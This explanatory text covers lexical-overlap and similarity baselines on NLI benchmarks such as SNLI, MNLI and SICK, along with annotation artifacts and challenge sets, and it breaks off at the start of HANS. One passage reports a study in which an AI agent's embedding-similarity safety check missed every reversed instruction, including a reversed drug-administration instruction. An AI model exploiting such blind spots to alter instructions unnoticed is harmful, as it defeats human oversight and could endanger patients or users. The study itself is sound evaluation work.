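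On a test set with equally common labels, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, but the scores for each label are still useful. On SNLI, the recall of Potts's classifier is 66% for contradiction, 39% for entailment and 26% for neutral. Its accuracy (43.4%) and macro-F1 (41.9%) are close despite these differences. Based on its precision figures, it predicted contradiction for about half of all pairs, although only a third of them were contradictions.

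### Which gaps are real

A score would change somewhat if researchers drew a different test set of the same size from the same source. The standard error estimates the typical size of that change. For an accuracy p on n pairs, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

On SNLI, researchers leave out the test pairs without a majority label, so about 9,800 remain. The three-label classifier's standard error is √(0.504 × 0.496 ÷ 9,800) = 0.0051, or about 0.5 points. SICK has half as many pairs, so the word-overlap baseline's standard error is larger, at √(0.562 × 0.438 ÷ 4,906) = 0.0071, or about 0.7 points. A gap is conventionally considered statistically significant if it is more than about two standard errors, since luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

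| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, 3 labels: classifier against majority | +16.2 | 0.5 | 32 |
| SNLI, 2 labels: edit distance against majority | +5.9 | 0.5 | 13 |
| SICK, 3 labels: word overlap against chance | +22.9 | 0.7 | 32 |
| SICK, 3 labels: word overlap against majority | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| SICK, 3 labels: classifier against majority | +12.9 | 0.7 | 20 |
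| SICK, 2 labels: edit distance against majority | −5.6 | 0.7 | −8 |

Only the gap between word overlap and the majority baseline on three-label SICK is too small to count, so that result is best described as a tie.

These calculations treat the majority baseline's accuracy as fixed, although it would also change with a different test set. A stricter method compares the two sets of answers pair by pair. Pairs that both methods get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the gap. If D is the number of pairs that exactly one method gets right, the standard error of the gap is roughly √D pairs, or √D ÷ n in accuracy. On three-label SICK, the majority baseline gets about 33 more pairs right than word overlap. If D were 1,000, the standard error would be about 32 pairs, and the gap would still not be significant. It would be significant only if D were below about 280.

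The published scores do not include D, but they set an upper bound on it. Even at that bound, edit distance scores about seven standard errors above the majority baseline on two-label SNLI and about five below it on two-label SICK.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they are not. SNLI has three hypotheses for most premises, and Marelli and colleagues built up to 13 SICK pairs from each original pair of sentences. In the worst case for SNLI, a method would get all three pairs with the same premise right or all three wrong. The standard error would then grow by a factor of √3, to about 0.9 points, which is still far smaller than the gaps in the table.

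The RTE test sets are much smaller, so their scores are less certain. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 points for 800 pairs and 2.0 points for the 600 pairs of the fifth challenge. The baseline by Mehdad and Magnini scores between 2.5 and 7 standard errors above chance in all five challenges. Its scores of 55.4% on the first challenge and 54.4% on the second do not differ significantly, but its 62.4% on the third is significantly higher than both.

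Jijkoun and de Rijke describe their plain overlap score of 54.3% as not significantly better than random. It is 2.4 standard errors above 50%, so it is significant at the usual 5% level but narrowly misses the 1% level, which requires about 2.6. They also found that the gain came from pairs the organisers had taken from news stories about the same event, on which plain overlap was right 86% of the time. When Jijkoun and de Rijke removed these pairs from the development and test sets, even their full system scored only 51.2%.

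## Why shared words predict entailment

A similarity score beats the majority baseline when the most common label at high scores differs from the most common label at low scores. In NLI benchmarks, high overlap correlates with entailment for two reasons. An entailed sentence tends to repeat words from its premise, whoever wrote it. Paid workers also wrote the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI, and the easiest way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise or replace them with more general ones.

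### The best accuracy a single score can give

Let P(label, s) be the share of all pairs that have a particular label and a particular score s. A rule that sees only the score must give the same label to every pair with that score. It gets the most pairs right by choosing the label that is most common among them, so:

best accuracy = sum over all values of s of the largest P(label, s)

The formula holds for any single feature, including the length of the hypothesis. As an illustration, here is an invented test set of 300 pairs, with 100 pairs for each label and three bands of coverage:

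| Coverage | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Best label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 55 | 25 | 20 | Entailment | 55 |
| Medium | 30 | 45 | 35 | Neutral | 45 |
| Low | 15 | 30 | 45 | Contradiction | 45 |

The best rule labels 145 of the 300 pairs correctly, or 48.3%, although it mislabels nearly half the pairs even in the high band. The majority baseline gets 33.3% because it uses the same label in all three bands. The best rule never does worse than this baseline, and it does better unless a single label is the most common, or tied for most common, in every band.

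With two labels, the same pairs give a much smaller gain. The high band then has 55 entailments and 45 non-entailments, and the other two bands are mostly non-entailments. The best rule gets 55 + 80 + 75 = 210 pairs right, or 70%, only 3.3 points above the majority baseline.

Even that gain would disappear if 11 of the entailments moved from the high band to the medium band. Non-entailment would then be the most common label in every band, so the best rule would be to always predict it. High coverage would still raise the probability of entailment from 33% to 49%, but this would not improve accuracy. This may be why word overlap only ties with the majority baseline on SICK.

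The formula assumes the true shares are known, but a baseline has to estimate them from training pairs. If the bands are so narrow that each contains only a few pairs, the label that looks best in a band may do so only by chance.

### Average overlap for each label

Three studies report average overlap by label for SNLI or MNLI. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2017) measures coverage in SNLI after dropping stop words. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) counts the hypothesis words missing from the premise in 8,500 MNLI pairs. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania, Chen and Bowman, 2020) computes Jaccard similarity for 2,750 MNLI pairs.

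| Benchmark | Measure | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Coverage without stop words (Lai and colleagues) | 59% | 41% | 33% |
| MNLI | Approximate coverage (from the counts by Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues) | 61% | 42% | 47% |
| MNLI | Jaccard similarity (Vania and colleagues) | 25% | 15% | 17% |

The second row is approximate because it comes from average counts. For example, the average entailed hypothesis has 11.4 words, 4.5 of which do not occur in the premise.

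Entailment has the highest average overlap in every row, but the order of neutral and contradiction varies. Based on these averages, a similarity-only baseline should label the middle band of scores "neutral" on SNLI and "contradiction" on MNLI.

The coverage scores for the different labels also overlap heavily. In SNLI, the standard deviation of coverage is 31 points for entailment and about 25 for the other labels, while the averages for entailment and neutral are 18 points apart. A bell curve is a rough approximation for a number between 0 and 1, but if coverage followed one for each label, the formula above would give a best accuracy of about 47%. This is close to the 50.4% that the SNLI classifier reached with BLEU, word overlap and the difference in length.

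### Entailed sentences repeat words in any text

A hypothesis follows from a premise only if it contains nothing that the premise leaves open. A hypothesis that repeats part of the premise usually meets this condition, and so does a paraphrase, which tends to keep the names and many of the nouns. But new content words often add new claims. "She bought a dog" does not entail "She bought a small dog", because the dog may not be small.

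Negated sentences are an exception because adding a detail to them can preserve entailment, as in Zaenen and colleagues' example of the clever spy. But negation is rare in SNLI, which is based on photo captions. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019) found "no", "not" or "n't" in only 1.1% of SNLI's entailments and 3.3% of its contradictions.

If the link between overlap and entailment came only from the habits of hypothesis writers, it would vanish in pairs of sentences that nobody wrote for the purpose. Vania and colleagues collected such pairs. One program searched news text and Wikipedia for similar sentences. Another took matching Wikipedia sentences in English and a second language and translated the foreign one into English. Workers then only had to choose a label. For comparison, other workers wrote hypotheses in the MNLI style for premises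 from news and Wikipedia. The average Jaccard similarities in the training sets were:

| Text | Origin of the pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 23.5% | 18.1% | 18.4% |
| News | Program matched similar sentences | 46.6% | 23.0% | 21.8% |
| Wikipedia | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 31.2% | 22.7% | 23.4% |
| Wikipedia | Program matched similar sentences | 52.7% | 29.7% | 31.7% |
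| Wikipedia | Program translated matching sentences | 41.3% | 24.6% | 20.0% |

The gap between entailment and the other labels is much larger in the automatic pairs, so hypothesis writers cannot be its only cause. The size of the gap is less informative, because the matching program favoured sentences that shared words. Vania and colleagues suspect that it also preferred identical sentences to ones merely similar in meaning. Nearly identical sentences have very high overlap and usually entail each other, so this preference would raise the average overlap for entailment.

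A second source of evidence is a benchmark that Lai and colleagues built from photo captions. Each premise consists of four captions that different people wrote for the same photo. The hypothesis is a simplified version of either the fifth caption or a caption for an unrelated photo. Lai and colleagues removed every pair with coverage above 50%, yet average coverage was still 34% for entailment, 28% for neutral and 23% for contradiction. The unrelated photos probably account for some of this difference, because their captions share few words with the premise and rarely follow from it.

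### How the writing task adds to the link

SNLI workers saw a photo caption without the photo. The instructions asked them to write one alternative caption that was "definitely a true description of the photo", one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MNLI workers did the same for a line of text, with examples suited to its genre. Neither set of instructions told workers to reuse or avoid the premise's words.

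The examples in the instructions may have influenced the workers, but they don't consistently pair entailment with high overlap. The entailed hypothesis has the lowest coverage of the three in SNLI's example about the dogs, but the highest in the MNLI instructions for non-fiction. The MNLI premise describes luxurious cottages by the shore, and the entailed hypothesis, which begins "The shoreline has plantation style homes near it", takes 11 of its 19 distinct words from the premise, a coverage of 58%. The neutral example has a coverage of 43%, and the contradiction has 43% or 50%, depending on how a program treats a misplaced apostrophe.

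Effort is a more general explanation. Workers had to write three hypotheses for each premise, and they could produce an entailed one without a new idea, just by deleting "hurriedly" or "in a garage" from the premise. A neutral hypothesis needs something that the premise does not settle, which usually means new words. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that workers may have overused overlap for entailed hypotheses to save effort, but they did not test this.

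The hypotheses themselves fit this explanation. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for words and sentence lengths that were typical of each label in SNLI. They found signs of several writing strategies:

- **Entailment:** Workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". They also replaced exact numbers with phrases like "at least" and left out people's gender.
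- **Neutral:** Workers added adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", or gave a cause or purpose for what the premise describes.
- **Contradiction:** Workers used negation, or an activity that excludes the one in the premise, such as sleeping.

Entailed hypotheses were also shorter. About 60% had seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis had nine. Gururangan and colleagues take this as a sign that workers wrote many entailed hypotheses by removing words from the premise. Hypotheses are also shorter than premises in a set of Korean language tests, which *KLUE* (2021) attributes to workers using only part of the information in a premise.

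These strategies affect overlap by different amounts. Deletion leaves coverage at 100%. Generalising a word lowers coverage, because "animal" does not match "dog", although the rest of the sentence may still match. Entailed hypotheses therefore tend to have higher coverage, but there are many exceptions. One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", has 40% coverage. The neutral one, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", has 50%, even though it adds a purpose that the premise does not mention.

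Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues tested the effect of the writing task directly. A pool of 19 annotators wrote hypotheses for premises from Wikipedia under several sets of conditions. In one, they typed into empty text boxes, as the MNLI workers had. In another, each box already contained a copy of the premise, which they could edit or delete. Their word counts imply the following approximate coverage:

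| Text box | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 78% | 57% | 61% |
| Copy of the premise | 83% | 75% | 78% |

When annotators edited a copy of the premise, the gap in word overlap between entailment and neutral fell from 21 points to 9. The effort explanation predicts this, because keeping the premise's words had become the easiest option for all three labels. The result is the best evidence that the procedure behind SNLI and MNLI strengthened the link between overlap and entailment. In a third condition, the boxes were pre-filled with a different sentence that resembled the premise. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues report no clear relationship between overlap and label for either kind of pre-filled box, but their averages for the third condition still imply a gap of 22 points.

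Forbidding high overlap does not remove the link either. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 wrote the hypotheses in *SEA-NLI* from a prompt that explicitly ruled out high overlap between the premise and the entailed hypothesis. The designers then discarded pairs that a simple word-based classifier or an existing NLI model labelled correctly, and had GPT-5.2 write replacements. In the resulting dataset, overlap still averaged 41% for entailment, 34% for contradiction and 30% for neutral. The overlap rule's F1, weighted by label frequency, fell from 57% before filtering to 54% on the standard test set and 40% on the hard one. It is unclear how much of the remaining link comes from the nature of entailment and how much from writing habits that GPT-5.2 shares with people.

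### Complete overlap is too rare to explain the scores

The simplest form of the shortcut is the lexical overlap heuristic, the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. Among the MNLI training pairs that fit this description, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 labeled entailment and 261 labeled something else, so the rule is right for 89% of these pairs.

However, these 2,419 pairs are only 0.6% of the 392,702 in the training set. A program that applied the rule to them and guessed on the rest would get about 1,350 more pairs right than one that guessed on every pair, a gain of a third of a percentage point in accuracy. If the program never answered "entailment" on the other pairs, the gain would rise to about half a point. Any larger gain from similarity on MNLI has to come from partial overlap.

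Complete overlap is more common in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of the other pairs. Predicting entailment in these cases is therefore right about 96% of the time, but they make up only 3% of pairs. The rule improves on guessing by about two percentage points, far less than the 16 points gained by the classifier that used similarity and length.

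The MNLI counts also reflect how workers wrote the hypotheses. In 1,274 of the 2,158 supporting pairs, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, which a worker can produce by cutting words from either end. Only 72 of the contradicting pairs have this form, so the rule is right 95% of the time for unbroken stretches. When the matching words are rearranged or have gaps between them, it is right 82% of the time (884 pairs against 189).

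The share of entailments depends on how overlap is measured, even among the pairs with the most overlap. Dasgupta and colleagues ranked the SNLI pairs by the number of shared words divided by the total number of words. Of the top 1,000 pairs, 51% were entailments, 41% were neutral and 8.5% were contradictions. The 51% is much lower than the 96% for complete coverage, probably because the two measures treat shortened sentences differently. A hypothesis that keeps half of the premise and adds nothing has complete coverage but ranks low on this list. One that repeats the whole premise and adds a detail ranks high, and the added detail often makes it neutral.

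### Why a trained model adopts the rule

Different reasons explain why a baseline scores well and why a neural network learns to rely on overlap. The baseline's score depends on the labels of all pairs, most of which have partial overlap. A network that can also use word order and meaning has better cues for many of those pairs. It may still apply the lexical overlap heuristic because very few training pairs contradict it.

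Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, which is the average penalty over the training pairs. The usual penalty for a pair is −log(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Pairs that contradict the heuristic make up only 0.07% of the MNLI training set, so they have little influence on the average.

A network could label some of the 261 pairs correctly without giving up the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a network could handle these with a second shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever it finds that pattern. The other 128 include "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". If a network gives the correct label a probability of 10% on each of these 128, the loss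 is 2.3 per pair, but together they add only 0.00075 to the average loss over the training set. A network that gave the correct label a probability of 90% on every training pair would have an average loss of 0.105, about 140 times as much.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that counterexamples are scarce in any NLI dataset built with the same procedure, because the MNLI pairs come from several genres. Dasgupta and colleagues make a similar argument about SNLI. They borrow the term "ecologically valid" from research on human judgement to describe a rule that works well in the environment where the learner acquired it, even if it fails elsewhere.

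Dasgupta and colleagues tested InferSent, a neural network trained on SNLI. For pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman", it usually answered "entailment". They then trained a new copy on SNLI mixed with about 40,000 comparisons, some of which reversed the order in this way. The new copy labelled almost all unseen comparisons correctly, and its accuracy on SNLI stayed at 85%. The network could therefore learn to tell such sentences apart, but training on SNLI alone had rarely required it.

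Min and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about BERT, a language model that learns from ordinary text before it is trained on NLI. They compared two explanations for why BERT neglects word order. Either it has not learned the necessary grammar, or it has, but MNLI contains too few examples that link that grammar to the task. Adding about 400 pairs with the subject and object swapped made BERT more sensitive to word order, even in some types of sentence that the new pairs did not include. Min and colleagues take this as support for the second explanation, although passive sentences remained difficult and may require grammar that BERT has not learned.

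The scarcity of counterexamples may not fully explain why models associate overlap with entailment. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested BERT before any NLI training by turning each pair into a fill-in-the-blank question. They found no bias towards either label, so the shortcut does not come from the ordinary text BERT was pretrained on. But a few NLI examples were enough to create a bias towards entailment, and balancing the overlap across labels only partly prevented it. BERT therefore seems to learn the overlap cue easily, even from a training set far too small to show that the cue is reliable.

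## Why similarity cannot pick out contradiction

Similarity works as a cue for entailment because entailed hypotheses tend to repeat words from the premise, but contradiction has no comparable link with similarity. Two sentences contradict each other only if they are about the same thing, so contradictory pairs are often similar too. They may differ only in one negation, an antonym (a word of opposite meaning), a number, or the roles of two participants. A similarity score reflects the size of the difference but not its kind.

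### How small the difference can be

Marelli and colleagues created SICK by editing sentences, and one of their examples starts from "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". With that sentence as the premise, the edited versions have the following coverage:

| Purpose of the edit | Hypothesis | Coverage | Without stop words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | A sea turtle is hunting for food. | 6/7 = 86% | 3/4 = 75% |
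| Contradiction | A sea turtle is not hunting for fish. | 7/8 = 88% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Same words, different meaning | A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea. | 7/9 = 78% | 4/4 = 100% |

The contradiction has higher coverage than the sentence with a similar meaning. Dropping stop words, including "not", widens the gap. The sentence in which the fish hunts the turtle then also has 100% coverage.

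People usually negate a sentence by adding a word and keeping the rest, whereas restating it in fresh words means replacing most of the original ones. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured the difference in word overlap on a small set of test sentences. Reversed sentences had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for complete restatements.

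Frias also tested a safety check from a working AI agent system. The check compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm if the cosine similarity of their embeddings fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", and the cosine was still 0.96.

### Why embeddings place antonyms close together

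Embeddings capture some of what words mean, but they don't reliably separate opposites from synonyms. A network learns a word's meaning largely from the words around it, and opposites appear in much the same surroundings. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". "Hot" and "cold" fit the same sentences, so they get similar embeddings. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) adds that members of one category, such as "cat" and "dog", can also look as similar as synonyms. In NLI, swapping one such word for another often produces a contradiction.

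Language models do represent the difference between synonyms and antonyms, but cosine similarity does not reveal it. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, compared the two in three models. In the middle layers, the average cosine was almost the same whether they paired synonyms with synonyms or with antonyms. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations to identify how two words are related. For antonyms, its best accuracy was 98% in Llama 3.1, the largest model, and 68% in the smallest.

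The same problem occurs with whole sentences. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

Cao repeated the comparison on a large collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. The first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 52% of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and in 23% of pairs rated above 0.8. Negating a sentence therefore does change its embedding, but only moderately, about as much as removing an important detail.

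An embedding model can even give contradictions very low scores on one set of texts and give very high scores to factual errors on another. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, reports these average cosine similarities for F2LLM-v2-80M, a small embedding model:

| Pair | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| SNLI entailment | 0.52 |
| SNLI neutral | 0.43 |
| SNLI contradiction | 0.30 |
| A passage and a faithful rewrite | 0.83 |
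| A passage and a copy with one altered fact | 0.99 |

The last two rows come from 8,327 passages. In one passage, the altered copy replaces "magnesium" with "beryllium" and changes nothing else. The altered copy scored higher than the faithful rewrite for 99.6% of the passages. Length explains part of this, since the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals on average. The altered copies still scored 0.12 higher in the quarter of passages whose rewrites had grown least, although even those rewrites could be more than three times as long as the original.

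On SNLI, a low cosine is weak evidence of contradiction. Among the altered copies, factual conflicts occur with a cosine near 1, so no single cut-off can identify contradictions in both datasets.

Better embeddings help only to a degree. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether more than 25 models placed a statement closer to a consistent statement than to a contradictory one. The best model was right 74% of the time, but only 57% when the contradictory statement had nearly the same words as the original. OpenAI's Text-Embedding-3-large scored 39% and 16%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

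Frias found that the strongest models do better when overlap is held constant. When paraphrases and reversals shared the same number of words with the original, the two best models scored the paraphrase higher than the reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons, though the test used only ten pairs of each kind. The best cut-off also differed between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs, typically by 0.26, so a single fixed cut-off would lose much of the benefit.

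### Where contradictions fall on SICK's scale

SICK's human relatedness ratings make it possible to test similarity without relying on any particular measure. Marelli and colleagues give these counts for the test set:

| Relatedness | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 451 | 0 | 452 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 615 | 59 | 674 |
| 3 to 4 | 65 | 1,398 | 496 | 1,959 |
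| 4 to 5 | 1,338 | 326 | 157 | 1,821 |
| Total | 1,404 | 2,790 | 712 | 4,906 |

The most common label is neutral in the first three bands and entailment in the last. Predicting the most common label in each band gives the relatedness rule described earlier, which is 77.5% accurate but never predicts contradiction.

One reason is that contradictions are rare in SICK. To remove that effect, each count can be divided by the total for its label, as if the three labels were equally common:

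| Relatedness | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.1% | 16.2% | 0% | Neutral |
| 2 to 3 | 0% | 22.0% | 8.3% | Neutral |
| 3 to 4 | 4.6% | 50.1% | 69.7% | Contradiction |
| 4 to 5 | 95.3% | 11.7% | 22.1% | Entailment |

Contradiction is now the most common label in the band from 3 to 4. The accuracy is (16.2 + 22.0 + 69.7 + 95.3) ÷ 3, or 67.7%. The rule finds 70% of the contradictions, and its precision for that label is 69.7 ÷ (4.6 + 50.1 + 69.7), or 56%. Similarity therefore helps somewhat in finding contradictions when they are as common as the other labels, but nearly half of the rule's contradiction predictions are wrong.

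That precision depends on the equal weights. On the actual test set, only 496 of the 1,959 pairs in the band are contradictions, so the precision is 25%. The rule gets those 496 pairs right but mislabels 1,398 neutral pairs that were correct before, so accuracy falls from 77.5% to 59.1%.

Contradictions are also close to the middle of the scale. If we score each pair at the midpoint of its band, the average relatedness is 3.6 for contradictions and 3.5 for the whole test set. *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2017) reports the same pattern, and the system it describes starts from a relatedness of 5 for entailments and 3 for the other two labels.

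Word overlap correlates only loosely with the human ratings (0.63), so an overlap baseline would do worse than these calculations suggest. For example, SICK pairs "Two children are lying in the snow and are making snow angels" with "Two angels are making snow on the lying children". Coverage is 89%, but people rated the pair 2.9.

In *Illinois-LH*, Lai and Hockenmaier (2014) describe the most accurate entailment system in the SICK competition and test its parts separately on a small set of trial pairs. A classifier that used only Jaccard similarity correctly identified 83% of the neutral pairs and 64% of the entailments, but none of the contradictions. The organisers' overlap baseline also identified no contradictions, even though it had a threshold for them.

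### Edited and freely written contradictions

The average similarity of contradictions depends on how people produced them. SICK's contradictions come from edits that keep most of the sentence, as in "The brown horse is near a red barrel at the rodeo" and "The brown horse is far from a red barrel at the rodeo". SNLI's workers could write anything false about the photo, and many described a different scene.

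*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives the SNLI example of "Several people are trying to climb a ladder in a tree" and "People are watching a ball game". Apart from stop words, the sentences share only "people". They contradict each other only because SNLI treats both as descriptions of the same photo, so they don't need to share words to have a common subject.

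This explains why contradictions have the lowest average coverage of the three labels in SNLI, but fall between neutral and entailment in SICK's human ratings. A baseline that learned from SNLI to label the least similar pairs as contradictions would be wrong about every SICK pair with a relatedness rating below 2, since none of them is a contradiction.

The two benchmarks also differ in the words that mark a contradiction. Negation is rare in SNLI's contradictions, and 12.2% of them contain a pair of antonyms. Dasgupta and colleagues found antonyms in 43.5% of contradictions when they looked only at SNLI pairs with very high overlap. Workers who kept most of the premise often contradicted it with an antonym.

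### Changing a single word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built a test in which overlap barely helps. They took premises from the SNLI training set and wrote each hypothesis by replacing one word, or occasionally a short phrase. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gives an entailment, while replacing "saxophone" with "electric guitar" gives a contradiction. If a premise has n distinct words and one changes to a new word, coverage is (n − 1) ÷ n, whatever the new word is.

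All the replacement words occur in the SNLI training set, so a model cannot fail just because a word is new. Three online workers checked each pair, and the final set has 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI, so people find the new pairs easier.

They tested three neural models from 2016 and 2017 that had learned word meanings only from text. They also tested KIM, a model with access to WordNet, a database that lists synonyms, antonyms and categories, and a simple rule that looks up the two swapped words in WordNet. The table gives accuracies in percent after training on SNLI, with separate columns for three kinds of replacement:

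| Model | SNLI test | New test | Synonyms | Antonyms | Ordinals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | 97.5 | 41.6 | 2.1 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 86.1 | 58.2 | 5.4 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 99.7 | 70.4 | 21.0 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | 92.1 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| WordNet rule | – | 85.8 | 70.5 | 95.5 | 40.7 |

Always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4% on the new test, more than any of these systems, so overall accuracy matters less than accuracy on each kind of replacement. The three text-only models did very well on synonyms, where the correct answer is entailment, and poorly on ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th", where the correct answer is contradiction. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the models did not recognise the synonyms and answered "entailment" because the sentences were nearly identical.

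The errors also fit the explanation about embeddings. Decomposable Attention keeps its word embeddings fixed during training, and its accuracy on contradictions fell steadily as the cosine similarity of the swapped words rose, from 46% at 0.5–0.6 to 20% above 0.9.

A model can learn particular opposites from labelled examples. ESIM correctly labelled about 40% of the contradictions whose two words had never been paired in SNLI's training contradictions, 91% of those with five to nine training examples, and 98.5% of those with 100 or more. This explains why the models did well on colours, which are common in photo captions, and badly on planets, which are rare. Adding MNLI to the training data raised the three models' overall scores to between 66% and 75%.

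### Contradiction has shortcuts of its own

Similarity misses many contradictions that can be detected from a single word. Lai and Hockenmaier trained a classifier only on whether either sentence contains "not", "no" or "nobody". It found 86.4% of the contradictions in SICK's trial pairs, compared with 77.0% for their full system. The percentages imply that there were only 74 contradictions, so the standard error is about 4 points.

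The negation cue also produces false alarms. The classifier labelled about 15% of the neutral pairs as contradictions, or roughly 40 errors compared with 64 correct detections. Marelli and colleagues call the approach "very brittle". They could have made it fail by also adding negation to some of the sentences with rearranged words.

In SNLI and MNLI, the hypothesis alone often gives away the label, because workers wrote it with that label in mind. A hypothesis-only baseline measures how much it gives away by predicting the label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and two-word sequences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network adapted from InferSent. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

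| Benchmark | Majority baseline | fastText | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| SICK | 56.9 | – | 56.9 |

A classifier by Bowman and colleagues that used similarity and length scored 50.4% on SNLI. A classifier that uses only the hypothesis is far more accurate. Adeola trained a classifier on the whole embeddings of both SNLI sentences and got 71.1%, but much of that accuracy could come from the hypothesis alone.

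The neural network gave every SICK pair the most common label, but this does not prove that SICK's hypotheses contain no cues. The training set is small, and the negation classifier, which had access to both sentences, scored 61.0% on the trial pairs.

Poliak and colleagues looked for the words responsible by calculating how often each word occurs with each label:

share for a label = hypotheses with the word and that label ÷ all hypotheses with the word

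The table shows some of the words with the highest shares in SNLI, along with words that Gururangan and colleagues found typical of each label in MNLI:

| Label | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | instrument (90%), least (90%), touching (83%) | some, yes, something |
| Neutral | tall (93%), competition (88%), because (83%) | because, popular, many |
| Contradiction | nobody (100%), asleep (91%), sleeping (88%) | no, never, nothing |

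The words that indicate contradiction are also the most frequent. "Sleeping", which rules out most of the activities in photo captions, occurs 108 times in the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted. The most frequent entailment word, "instrument", occurs 20 times.

Trained models do much better on pairs with such cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that fastText labelled correctly and pairs it got wrong. Three neural models given both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the first group but 69% to 73% on the second. Some pairs in the second group may be harder for other reasons, so the gap does not measure the effect of the cues exactly.

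Hypotheses written by language models contain even stronger cues. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the hypotheses these models wrote, compared with 72% on SNLI. The word "swimming" appeared in about 16,000 of the hypotheses GPT-4 wrote for the training set. Of these, 92% were contradictions, and they made up roughly a third of all the contradictions GPT-4 wrote.

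Words such as "less" are only a shortcut for detecting contradiction, because they can appear with any label. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man", which contradicts "The woman is less cheerful than the man" but entails "The man is less cheerful than the woman". Both hypotheses contain the same words. InferSent usually labeled both kinds of hypothesis as contradictions, and it was right on 50.4% of the pairs, about the same as guessing between the two labels.

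## Using HANS to test whether a model relies on overlap

A baseline's score shows that a benchmark contains a cue, but not whether a particular model uses it. Entailed hypotheses tend to repeat words from the premise, so even a model that fully understood both sentences would answer "entailment" more often when overlap is high. BERT labels about 84% of MNLI pairs correctly, and that accuracy could come from understanding the sentences, from shortcuts, or from both.

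To test whether a model relies on overlap, researchers need pairs on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. A test set built around such pairs is called a challenge set. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set for lexical overlap. In each of its 30,000 pairs, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs.

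### Three nested heuristics

HANS tests for the lexical overlap heuristic and two narrower versions of it. In the examples, an arrow separates the premise from the hypothesis:

| Heuristic | A premise entails any hypothesis that is … | Correct | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of its words | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
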